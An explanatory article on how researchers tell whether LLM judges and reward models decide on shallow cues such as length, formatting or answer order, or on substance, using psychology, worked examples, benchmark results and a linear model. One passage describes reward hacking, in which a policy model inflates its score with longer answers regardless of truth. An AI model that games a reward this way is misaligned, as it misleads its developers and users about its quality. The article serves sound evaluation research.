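# Heuristic and deliberate evaluation in LLM judges and reward models

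## What do heuristic and deliberate evaluation mean for an automated judge?

An automated judge is a language model that evaluates a response, usually one that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare models and to supply the scores that models learn from during training. In heuristic evaluation, shallow cues determine the verdict. These are features of the response or its presentation, such as length, order or stated authorship, that can accompany quality but do not themselves make a response good. In deliberate evaluation, the judge reaches its verdict by checking the response against what the task requires.

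Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, and a judge has two answers to compare. The short one reads "No. 91 = 7 × 13." The long one defines a prime, explains that it is enough to test the primes up to the square root of 91 (about 9.5), and tests 2, 3, 5 and 7 under separate headings. It correctly rules out 2, 3 and 5, but then says that 7 does not divide 91 because 7 × 12 = 84, which leaves 7 over, and confidently concludes that 91 is prime. Heuristic evaluation based on length, layout or a show of method ranks the long answer first. Deliberate evaluation checks that 7 × 13 is 91 and ranks the short answer first.

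If the number is changed to 97 in the question and both answers, the short answer becomes false, while the long one, with a remainder of 6, is right that 97 is prime. Both kinds of evaluation now rank the long answer first, so a correct verdict on one pair does not show which kind of evaluation produced it.

### Three kinds of judge

A scalar reward model is a language model with an output layer that returns one number per response. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers generally use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength and set the probability that A beats B to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its score r, this becomes

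P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88 and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so a single score means little by itself, and scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of −10 and −11.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the marked response. If the network scores that response 1 point above the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores it 1 point below, the loss is about 1.31, and the push to raise its relative score is nearly three times as strong. The loss does not depend on why the response was preferred, so anything that raises its score relative to the other's will lower the loss, whether that is sensitivity to correct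 arithmetic or to headings.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on one response or a pair. The prompt usually contains the question, the response or responses, and some criteria. The verdict may be a grade or a letter. A generative reward model plays the same role in training as a scalar reward model, but it writes text before its verdict, usually to give reasons for it.

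These judges can also be divided more simply into direct judges, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and reasoning judges, which write their reasoning (the rationale) before the verdict. Scalar reward models are always direct judges. An LLM judge can be either, and sometimes one line of the prompt determines which.

### Where the terms come from

The words "heuristic" and "deliberate" come from psychology, where dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberative kind. Evans and Stanovich (2013) call the distinction ancient and widespread in philosophy and psychology. Kahneman (2018), in the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, placed intuitive judgement between the automatic operations of perception and the deliberate operations of reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a self-published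 guide for engineers, the labels "System 1" for the fast kind and "System 2" for the slow kind come from Stanovich and West. Roitman also recounts an early finding by Wason and Evans that people who failed a logic puzzle had chosen their answers by superficial matching, but often gave reasons that had little to do with it.

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012; first printed in 2002) discusses a survey of 84 people at the 1969 meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Society and the American Psychological Association. The respondents, several of whom had written statistics textbooks, put too much confidence in the results of small samples, although most of them could have worked out the correct answers with a quick calculation. A judge that can factorise 91 when asked but still ranks the long answer first may likewise be failing to use an ability it has.

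Kahneman and Frederick's explanation is attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead. For the pair above, the hard question is whether the conclusion is true, and an easier one is whether the answer looks like careful work. Attribute substitution is a more useful explanation than carelessness because it predicts the direction of the errors. A judge that assesses apparent care instead of truth should do well when the more careful-looking answer is also the correct one, and should wrongly favour that answer when it isn't.

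The psychological work closest to the judge's task is about persuasion, where a person reads a message and decides whether to accept it. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which readers work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they use a simple rule such as agreeing with people they like. She recruited 207 undergraduates to read an interview with a university administrator who argued for an unpopular position, for instance that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. The administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates earlier in the interview, and gave either six arguments or two. Some readers expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and others a different topic.

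Readers who expected to discuss the topic moved further towards the administrator's position when he gave six arguments, and his likability had no effect on them. The other readers responded to his likability but not to the number of arguments. A second experiment set the cue against the content, much as the two answers about 91 do. Readers with little at stake moved significantly more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. Readers with more at stake moved slightly more after the five arguments from the unlikable speaker.

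This design has a complication that also applies to language models. Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of the content, but *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), a later statement of the theory, lists it among the easily noticed cues and includes "argument length equals argument strength" among the rules of thumb. A reader who simply counted arguments would have responded more to six than to two without weighing any of them. Chaiken had anticipated some of this. She secretly timed the reading and asked participants to list their thoughts, and she concluded that thoughts about the message accounted for the effect in the involved group. The ambiguity is at least as troublesome for an automated judge, because a longer response often does contain more of what the user needs, so a score that rises with length doesn't prove that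 length itself raises the score.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood also explain that people prefer the less demanding mode and, if able, switch to the more demanding one when they are less confident in a judgement than they want to be. This part of the theory transfers poorly to automated judges. A standard scalar reward model runs every response through the same layers, however hard the case is and however much the result matters. How much a reasoning judge writes depends on its prompt and training, and there is no particular reason to assume that a gap in confidence governs it.

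Under the theory, effortful evaluation can still be biased. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that a person who wants to defend an existing opinion can read closely and at length while attending mostly to whatever supports it. Chaiken and Maheswaran, in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), varied the credibility of a message's source, the clarity of its arguments and the importance of the task. When the task was unimportant, credibility alone determined attitudes. When the task was important and the message was clear, the arguments alone did. When the task was important but the message was ambiguous, credibility also biased how participants read the arguments. A reasoning judge could similarly write a long rationale justifying the response that a shallow cue already favoured.

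### The case against two systems

Many psychologists doubt that the mind divides in this way. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, examined the concepts and experiments behind two-system theories and concluded that the theories "currently provide little scientific advance". Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, set out the core of that critique, which is that properties such as speed and effort vary by degree and do not reliably occur together, and that the supposed systems do not operate independently of each other.

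For automated judges, the important complaint about two-system theories is that the properties they group together fail to occur together. These theories describe intuitive judgement as associative, quick, unconscious, effortless, heuristic and error-prone, and deliberate judgement as the opposite on all six counts. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer point out that six either-or properties allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a two-system theory includes only two of them. Nobody had seriously tested whether the other 62 occur.

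Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that all judgements apply rules of the form "if this cue, then this judgement", and that the same rule can operate quickly or slowly, with or without awareness. For example, a baseball outfielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, but may not be able to explain this rule. Sailors learn the same rule explicitly to tell whether another boat is on a collision course.

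They also cite experiments on the rule that experts are usually right. When a single line of text stated the speaker's expertise, people relied on the rule mostly when they had little capacity or motivation to think. But people relied on it mostly when they had plenty of both if the experimenters put the same information in a long curriculum vitae, so using a shallow cue can take effort.

Judgments that take less effort can be more accurate. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer report a comparison across 20 studies in which tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, predicted better on average than multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue. Experienced handball players made better decisions with no time to think than after inspecting a scene for 45 seconds. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that how well a rule performs depends on how well it fits the environment in which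 people use it.

Defenders of dual-process theory no longer use the whole list of properties to define the two kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich now define the fast kind by its autonomy, meaning that it runs without using working memory, and the slow kind by its use of working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thought. Under these definitions, a difference in speed is typical but not essential. De Neys argues that dual-process theories also assume, without good support, that fast, intuitive thinking cannot produce some correct responses.

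Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, analysed 60 choices from each of 128 people, who picked the better of two stocks on the advice of four experts with known records of accuracy. One group was told to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to take its time and reflect. The instructions changed decision times substantially but did not change the distribution of strategies. In both groups, the same model, in which all the cues influence the choice in parallel, best fitted most participants. The reflective group's choices came closer to the rational standard, but there was no sign that people had switched to a different procedure. Similarly, when an automated judge becomes more accurate after writing reasons, the improvement does not by itself show that it has switched procedures.

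### How a verdict is produced and what it rests on

Whether or not the two-system theory survives in psychology, the critics' argument gives a good reason to separate two questions about judges. The first is whether a judge gives its verdict directly or after written reasoning, and the second is whether the verdict is based on shallow cues or substance. In a footnote, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer make a similar distinction among the theories they criticise. Some theories classify judgements by the information people use, such as source cues or arguments, and others classify them by the kind of process. Chaiken's theory began as the first type, while the theories of System 1 and System 2 are the second.

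Writing about AI often conflates how a judge computes with what its verdict depends on. Roitman classes large language models as System 2, because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reward models as System 1, because they map an input to a score in a single pass. He offers this as an analogy for organising designs by how they compute. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it does not show what a verdict depends on. It also fits awkwardly even as a description of computation, since an LLM judge that answers with a single letter generates only one token.

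An earlier paper by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, defined fast and slow judgements more carefully, by the time they take and whether people use outside information. It explicitly did not define them by the underlying mental process, because people can also apply analysis quickly. The researchers collected thousands of probability estimates on two tasks, numerical comparisons and the truth of political statements. For the numerical questions, people had 15 seconds for a first estimate, then 60 more seconds, then 180 more. The slow estimates were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. They warned that the dataset had serious limitations, so the size of that gap should not carry much weight.

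With the two questions separate, there are four combinations, and the pair of answers about 91 can illustrate each of them.

| | Verdict rests on shallow cues | Verdict rests on substance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | A scalar reward model scores the long answer higher, and does so for 91 and 97 alike. | A scalar reward model scores the short answer higher for 91 and the long answer higher for 97. |
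| Reasoning judge | An LLM judge writes that the long answer is thorough and tests every divisor, then picks it. | An LLM judge writes out 7 × 13 = 91, finds the slip in the last step of the long answer, then picks the short one. |

A direct judge could track substance without visibly checking anything, because a large network does a great deal of computation between reading a response and returning a number. It could also have learned facts such as the factors of 91 from its training text. It is more likely to struggle with problems that need many steps, each dependent on the one before, because a single pass may not allow enough computation. Written reasoning provides some of the extra computation, but how far it reduces reliance on shallow cues has to be tested.

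A judge that writes out its reasoning can still favor an answer for its length. It might praise the answer's thoroughness without checking the arithmetic, or it might state outright that the longer answer wins because it is more complete. Chaiken and Ledgerwood allow for people who consciously decide to use a heuristic, and a judge that states its heuristic is still evaluating heuristically. "Deliberate" therefore means that the verdict would change if the response stopped meeting the task's requirements, whether or not the evaluation is slow, lengthy or explicit.

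Few real verdicts will be purely heuristic or purely deliberate. A judge's score may depend on both correctness and length, so that the short answer about 91 beats a two-paragraph rival but loses to a ten-paragraph one. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the same of people, in whom the two modes can add to each other, weaken each other or interact. For most judges, it therefore makes sense to ask how much each kind of feature affects the verdict.

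### Terms for looking inside a judge and for training on its scores

Some researchers study this by examining the model's internal computation. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to test what they can read from them, such as whether a response is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the verdict may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the computation and see whether the verdict changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations, ablation removes a component of the network, and patching copies activations from another run, for example from the question about 97 into the question about 91.

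A judge's verdicts matter most when another model learns from them. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes responses, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the policy model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. If a judge gives the long answer about 91 a higher score than the short one, a policy model can gain by writing longer answers, whether or not they are true. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's point that a rule is only as good as its fit with the environment is especially relevant here, because training changes the environment. Length may be a fair guide to quality among the responses that people originally compared, but a much poorer one after thousands of training steps that rewarded length.

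## How do researchers test what a verdict rests on?

A single correct verdict can come from either heuristic or deliberate evaluation, so researchers compare verdicts on inputs that differ in one respect. They might change only an answer's length, or only its content, and check whether the verdict changes. The main difficulty is changing one thing at a time, because most ways of making an answer longer or more polished also alter its content.

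### Changing a cue while the content stays fixed

If a judge gives different scores to two versions of an answer with the same content, either the cue or chance caused the difference. Many LLM judges sample their words at random, so they can give two different verdicts on identical input. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a library of tests for LLM judges, therefore includes a test that submits exact duplicates.

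The cleanest experiments leave the answer unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines seven biases in LLM judges, and for four of them the researchers only added notes before or after the answer. Adding a label that states a source or date also leaves the answer unchanged. Two other biases, verbosity and sentiment, required changes to the wording, so six computer science graduate students compared 500 rewritten answers with the originals to check that the facts, logic and overall quality were preserved. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how judges rate research ideas, used a similar check in which two annotators compared 320 ideas with restyled versions. The results supported the claim that the rewriting had mainly changed the style.

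Human checks catch large changes in meaning, but a model that rewrites an answer may also make small, unrequested changes. *RATE* (2024) offers a way to correct for these. Suppose researchers want to know how sentiment affects a reward model's scores. They have a language model rewrite a positive response as negative, then rewrite the result as positive again. If the first rewrite had changed only the sentiment, the second would restore the original distribution of scores. It often doesn't, so the method compares the two rewritten versions with each other instead of comparing either with the original. Both versions carry the side effects of rewriting, which roughly cancel if they are similar in both directions.

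Dev and colleagues tested whether layout affects verdicts by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation without changing any words. On two of their benchmarks, one of harmful requests and one of school essays, four LLM judges had their lowest average scores on these layout tests. However, each test used only ten items, so one verdict changes a result by ten percentage points. On the essays, a judge also had to give exactly the expected mark from 1 to 6 to pass. Across the essay tests, the judges' marks differed from the expected ones by less than half a mark on average, so many of the failures were probably off by only one mark.

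If a verdict stays the same when researchers change one cue, such as length, they can rule out only that cue, and only for that pair of answers. Even that conclusion may be wrong if one answer is much better, because a moderate preference for length won't outweigh a large difference in quality. Numerical scores and pairs of answers close in quality reveal smaller effects.

Ruling out a cue can still be informative. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined why judges grade real students' mathematics badly. One possible reason was that students write less tidily than language models do. The study took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format that kept the reasoning. The grade was still wrong by at least two points in 88.9% of cases, so untidy presentation was not the main cause.

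Results about particular cues also go out of date. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that their measure of verbosity bias was below 0.011 for every model. They contrast this with effects of 20 to 40% reported in 2023. Current LLM judges may have little general preference for length, but this result doesn't establish whether the same is true of scalar reward models.

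### Changing the content while the cues stay fixed

In the reverse experiment, researchers make an answer wrong but keep its length, layout and tone. A judge that checks the answer should change its verdict. The switch from 91 to 97 in the earlier example works the same way, except that the question changes too.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives an example in which the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. If the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these scores, the model gave the correct answer an almost exactly 50% chance of being better than the short wrong answer, and gave the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of being better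 than the correct one.

Automatic edits make this kind of test easy to run, but some of them also change a cue such as length. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters numbers, deletes names, shuffles sentences and cuts sentences from the end. Altering a number barely changes an answer's length or layout, but cutting sentences makes the answer shorter as well as worse. A judge that simply favoured longer answers would therefore pass without detecting the missing content.

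Edits should also run in both directions, since a judge that leans towards one verdict will pass any test for which that verdict is correct. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents' actions so that 16 broke the grading criteria and 16 met them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 15 of the records that met the criteria but on only 11 of those that broke them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned the other way, with 12 right verdicts on the records that met the criteria and 14 on those that broke them. The edits were hard to automate, and people had to repair 14 of the 16 records meant to break the criteria.

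A judge may fail a content test because it relies on shallow cues or because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error. A reward model without knowledge of quantum physics would give an answer the same score whether it said "superposition" or "entanglement," even if length had no effect on its scores. Success is better evidence, but a wrong word in a familiar sentence also makes the sentence unusual, and a judge could react to that without checking the claim.

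### Swapping the order of the answers

To test whether a judge that compares two answers relies on their order, researchers present each pair in both orders without changing the text. They count how often the judge picks the same position both times, which means its verdict flipped to the other answer. The test doesn't apply to scalar reward models, which score each response separately.

Checking whether a judge keeps its verdict when two answers swap places is a fairly weak test, because a judge that always picks the longer answer will pass regardless of content. Repeating the pair in the same order is an even weaker test. Norman and colleagues found that judges with high consistency on repeated trials often had severe position bias, which makes sense because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time.

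The prompt that makes a judge most consistent may not make it most accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried nine ways of prompting GPT-4 on a benchmark called LLMBar. GPT-4 was most consistent when prompted to reconcile its own conflicting verdicts. It then gave the same verdict whichever response came first on 97.5% of pairs, and was right 83.0% of the time. With the most accurate prompt, it was right 85.4% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.8% of pairs.

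Some benchmarks include the order swap in their scoring. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guesses afresh each time will therefore be right on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero. *JudgeBench* uses 50% as the baseline for random guessing, which is correct for reward models and for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is swapped. Several LLM judges scored well below 50%, including PandaLM at 13%, but this may reflect contradictory verdicts more than any preference for wrong answers.

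### Conflict sets and the problem of difficulty

In a conflict set, shallow cues favour the worse answer in each pair. A judge that merely lacks knowledge should score near chance on these pairs, so a score below chance is good evidence that the judge follows the cues.

LLMBar contains 319 conflict pairs, called Adversarial, and 100 ordinary pairs, called Natural. In every pair, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. To build the largest group of conflict pairs, Zeng and colleagues paired each instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset. A fairly weak model answered the original instruction, and the competing answer was a stronger writer's response to the similar one. The judge therefore had to choose between a plain answer to the right request and a polished answer to the wrong one. For a second group, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction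 and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 also wrote some attractive but unhelpful answers directly, and the researchers made the remaining pairs by hand.

LLMBar thus sets instruction following against polish. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the Natural pairs and 73.1% of the Adversarial ones. Polish may not explain the whole gap, because Zeng and colleagues also filtered the Adversarial pairs for difficulty. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. This selection partly explains why ChatGPT later scored below chance on the set. The filter would also have kept pairs that were difficult for reasons unrelated to polish.

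A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge follows length in a share w of cases and otherwise judges content with accuracy a. The longer answer is better in 70% of ordinary pairs and 20% of conflict pairs, and the judge is right on 80% of the ordinary pairs and 60% of the conflict pairs. Then

0.7w + (1 − w)a = 0.8

0.2w + (1 − w)a = 0.6.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5w = 0.2, so w = 0.4. Putting this into the first equation gives 0.6a = 0.52, so a is about 0.87. The judge appears to follow length in two cases out of five and to assess content well in the rest.

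The subtraction works only because a is the same in both equations. If the conflict pairs are also harder, the accuracy on content needs a separate value for each set, which leaves two equations with three unknowns. All of the following judges would produce the observed 80% and 60%:

| Share of cases decided by length | Accuracy on content, ordinary pairs | Accuracy on content, conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
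| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100% |

The judge in the top row ignores length but judges content less accurately on the conflict pairs. If that drop in accuracy is d, then w = (0.2 − d)/(0.5 − d), so a drop of 12.5 percentage points halves the estimate of w from 0.4 to 0.2. To estimate w properly, researchers need to know d or design the test so that d is close to zero.

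RM-Bench does the latter by using the same answers in both arrangements. For each of 1,327 prompts on general chat, code, mathematics and safety, Liu and colleagues start with a correct and an incorrect response. In most cases, GPT-4o wrote both. They produce each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" if the correct response has the richer style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the incorrect response has the richer style.

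Of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code it was right only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The hypothetical model above gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Following style would be right in every easy comparison and wrong in every hard one, so w is the difference between the easy and hard scores, about 0.42, and a is about 0.81. These numbers summarise the reward model's behaviour and do not describe how it works. A scalar reward model probably combines many features into one score rather than switching between two strategies from pair to pair.

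The easy comparisons are as necessary as the hard ones, because a conflict set that opposes a cue in only one direction rewards the opposite bias. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard comparisons without reading for content. Among the 20 models that Liu and colleagues list, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best score on the hard comparisons, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on the easy ones, so it seems to lean towards plainer answers.

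RM-Bench controls formatting better than it controls length. GPT-4o was told to leave the content unchanged when it removed the Markdown, but it made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. Correct chat responses average 351 tokens in the detailed plain version and 40 in the concise one, so the concise version must leave out a great deal of information.

### Testing substance without an opposing cue

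JudgeBench instead tries to make the two answers look alike. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly answer difficult questions from college exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time and made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't find the better one by recognising the better writer. They also removed cases where an automatic checker had rejected a correct answer because of its format. They did not make the answers equal in length, so some cues could remain.

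This method makes the pairs especially hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but on only 44.8% of a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. A low score on JudgeBench therefore often reflects a lack of ability. When the researchers had models solve the questions themselves, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and other models showed similarly small differences overall. In programming, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the 42 questions but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Part of that gap may come from contradictory verdicts, but the model may also have failed to use an ability it had.

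*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) groups its tests by the kind of requirement an answer can fail to meet. It has 1,865 prompts, most of which are previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six parts, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The Factuality part contains subtle false statements, and the Focus part contains responses that drift from the request, made with a method like LLMBar's. Three other parts cover mathematics, safety and precise instructions. The sixth part, Ties, has questions with many correct answers.

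The quality of the labels varies between parts of RewardBench 2. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand, but for Factuality they relied on two language models that had to agree, so any error the two shared would enter the answer key. The reward model with the best average in the original results also scored unevenly, with 98.4% on the Focus items but only 66.3% on those with precise instructions. RewardBench 2 is more useful for finding out which failures a judge can detect than which cues mislead it, because the researchers did not systematically set cues against correctness.

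### When length and format are part of quality

All of these tests assume that researchers can tell a shallow cue from a real merit, which is sometimes doubtful. Someone who asks whether 91 is prime because they want to learn how to test for primes gets more from a worked explanation than from "No, 91 = 7 × 13." This leads to the objection that some sensitivity to length and layout is not an error, since a judge that ignored them entirely would be worse.

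Tan and colleagues answer by ranking three criteria. A response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then suit the reader's preferred style. Under this ranking, a judge may use length to choose between two correct answers but must not let it outweigh a factual mistake. The ranking is probably too strict for everyday use, since a long, helpful answer with one trivial mistake may serve a reader better than a terse answer with none. But it helps identify which results the objection could undermine.

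When a test changes only a cue, such as length or formatting, the change might also affect the answer's quality, so a judge could be right to change its score. Dev and colleagues expect the same score for a version of an answer with "additional explanation", although the explanation might help a reader. They also expect a school essay to get the same marks after changes to spacing and indentation, although a teacher might reasonably care about paragraph breaks. Conflict pairs mostly avoid this problem, because the longer or better-formatted answer in those pairs fails at the task. *BabelJudge* avoids it by repeating sentences that are already in the answer, which adds only length.

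For some tasks, the judge should check the surface of the text. The precise instructions in RewardBench 2 include "Answer without the letter u". To evaluate a response to that request deliberately, a judge has to look at the letters, and one that had learned to disregard form would do badly. Whether a feature counts as a shallow cue therefore depends on the task, so researchers need to establish what the task requires before they run the test.

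The Ties part of RewardBench 2 suggests a way to allow for harmless preferences. A model asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green", and a reward model may well score one slightly higher. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model can therefore slightly prefer "red" and still pass, but it fails if that preference is as large as the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

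### Limiting what a judge may write

Researchers can also hold the answers fixed and vary how much the judge writes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, compares a one-word verdict within a limit of 10 tokens against a verdict after step-by-step reasoning, with up to 8,192 tokens for models with a built-in thinking mode. The two conditions also differed in prompt and sampling. The prompt for the quick verdict told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the thinking mode used random sampling while the quick verdict did not. Models that always think before answering could not give a quick verdict, because they used up all 10 tokens before reaching one.

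*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) makes a closer comparison by running the same judge with and without reasoning and recording the change in accuracy and the extra tokens used. Tan and colleagues similarly varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini under a fixed prompt, and its score on JudgeBench rose from 70.6% at low effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Such results show that more computation improves verdicts, but not why. For the hypothetical judge, accuracy could rise because a went up or because w went down. To tell these apart, researchers need to run each setting on pairs where the cue sometimes favours the better answer and sometimes the worse one, as in RM-Bench.

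At the extreme, researchers let the judge write nothing. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can compare the logits for "X" and "Y" at the first position and take the token with the higher logit as the verdict. This takes little compute and always yields a verdict, even when the judge would have written something other than "X" or "Y".

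In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how this affects tests of answer order. They gave five small open-weight judges pairs from JudgeBench and LLMBar, with a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". The three Qwen3 judges still did not begin with a verdict on 12 to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model and the answer labels. The figure was below 3% for the other two judges. The researchers then compared the forced reading of the first token with the verdict the same judge reached when they let it write.

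On the 924 pairs where a judge did not lead with a verdict, the forced reading flipped with answer order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for verdicts read after generation. In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced reading, the judge picked the first answer both times. The verdicts after generation were not much better than guesses, since independent guesses would flip on half of the pairs. The judge was close to chance on these pairs under either method, which explains why the choice of method hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy moved by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels. However, the forced reading made the judge's indecision look like a strong preference for whichever answer came first.

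Using forced readings to represent a judge's quick verdicts could therefore overstate how much writing reduces position bias. The problem is hard to predict because how often a judge leads with a verdict varies with the labels and the benchmark. On the same benchmark, changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B did so from 51% to 68%. On LLMBar, which has shorter and less technical pairs, the share was 100%. The judges also sometimes opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of the pairs that Villuri and colleagues checked. The large effect comes from one model family with at most 8 billion parameters, so its size in frontier judges is unknown.

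Reading probabilities after the judge has written its reasons fails in a different way. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been nearly as probable as the chosen verdict when a judge wrongly picked a side. Requiring a single-letter answer did not help, because the most likely alternatives to that letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text. Xu then had the judge write its reasoning before its verdict, as it normally does, and read the probabilities at the verdict word.

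The probability of the chosen verdict was at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses, which apparently all came from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In the 57 cases where the judge chose a side although the dataset's label was "conflicting", that word was not among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu attributes this to the judge having already stated its conclusion in prose, so that the verdict word only repeated it. A probability near 1 at that point shows that the verdict agrees with the preceding text, but not how close the decision was.

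## Why do reward models learn to follow shallow cues?

Preference training gives weight to any feature that predicts which response someone marked as better, whether or not that feature relates to quality. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that a learner minimising its error on one dataset will exploit the accidental correlations in it, then fail where those correlations change.

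Length can predict which response in a pair raters prefer for two reasons. Raters may like long responses for their length. Or they may care only about content, but better content tends to come in longer responses, and the reward model relies on length because it assesses content too poorly. The second possibility is less obvious because it gives the reward model a bias towards length that no rater has.

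### A linear example

Suppose each response has a content quality C and a length L, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The label is a number, Y = 2C + noise, so length has no effect of its own. The model knows the length exactly, but its reading of the content is S = C + e, where e is an unrelated error with variance 1. It predicts the label as aS + bL, and least squares chooses the weights a and b that make the average squared error smallest. Those weights satisfy

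a × Var(S) + b × Cov(S, L) = Cov(S, Y)

a × Cov(S, L) + b × Var(L) = Cov(L, Y).

The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance with length is still 0.5, because the reading error is unrelated to length. The label has covariance 2 with S and 2 × 0.5 = 1 with L. So

2a + 0.5b = 2

0.5a + b = 1.

The solution is a ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ 0.57. If two responses have identical content and one is a standard deviation longer, the model scores the longer one 0.57 points higher. To get the same score on average, the shorter response needs content that is about two-thirds of a standard deviation better.

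If the model reads content without error, the variance of S drops to 1 and the first equation becomes a + 0.5b = 2. The weights are then 2 for content and 0 for length, even though the labels and the correlation have not changed. If the reading error has variance v, the weights are a = 1.5/(0.75 + v) and b = v/(0.75 + v).

| Variance of the reading error | Weight on content | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
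| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Very large | near 0 | near 1 |

The model relies more on length when it measures substance less accurately, because length partly predicts the content that the model misses. On the training data, using length reduces the average squared error, excluding label noise, from 2 to 1.71. But on new responses whose length is unrelated to their content, the same weights give an error of 2.37, which is worse than ignoring length.

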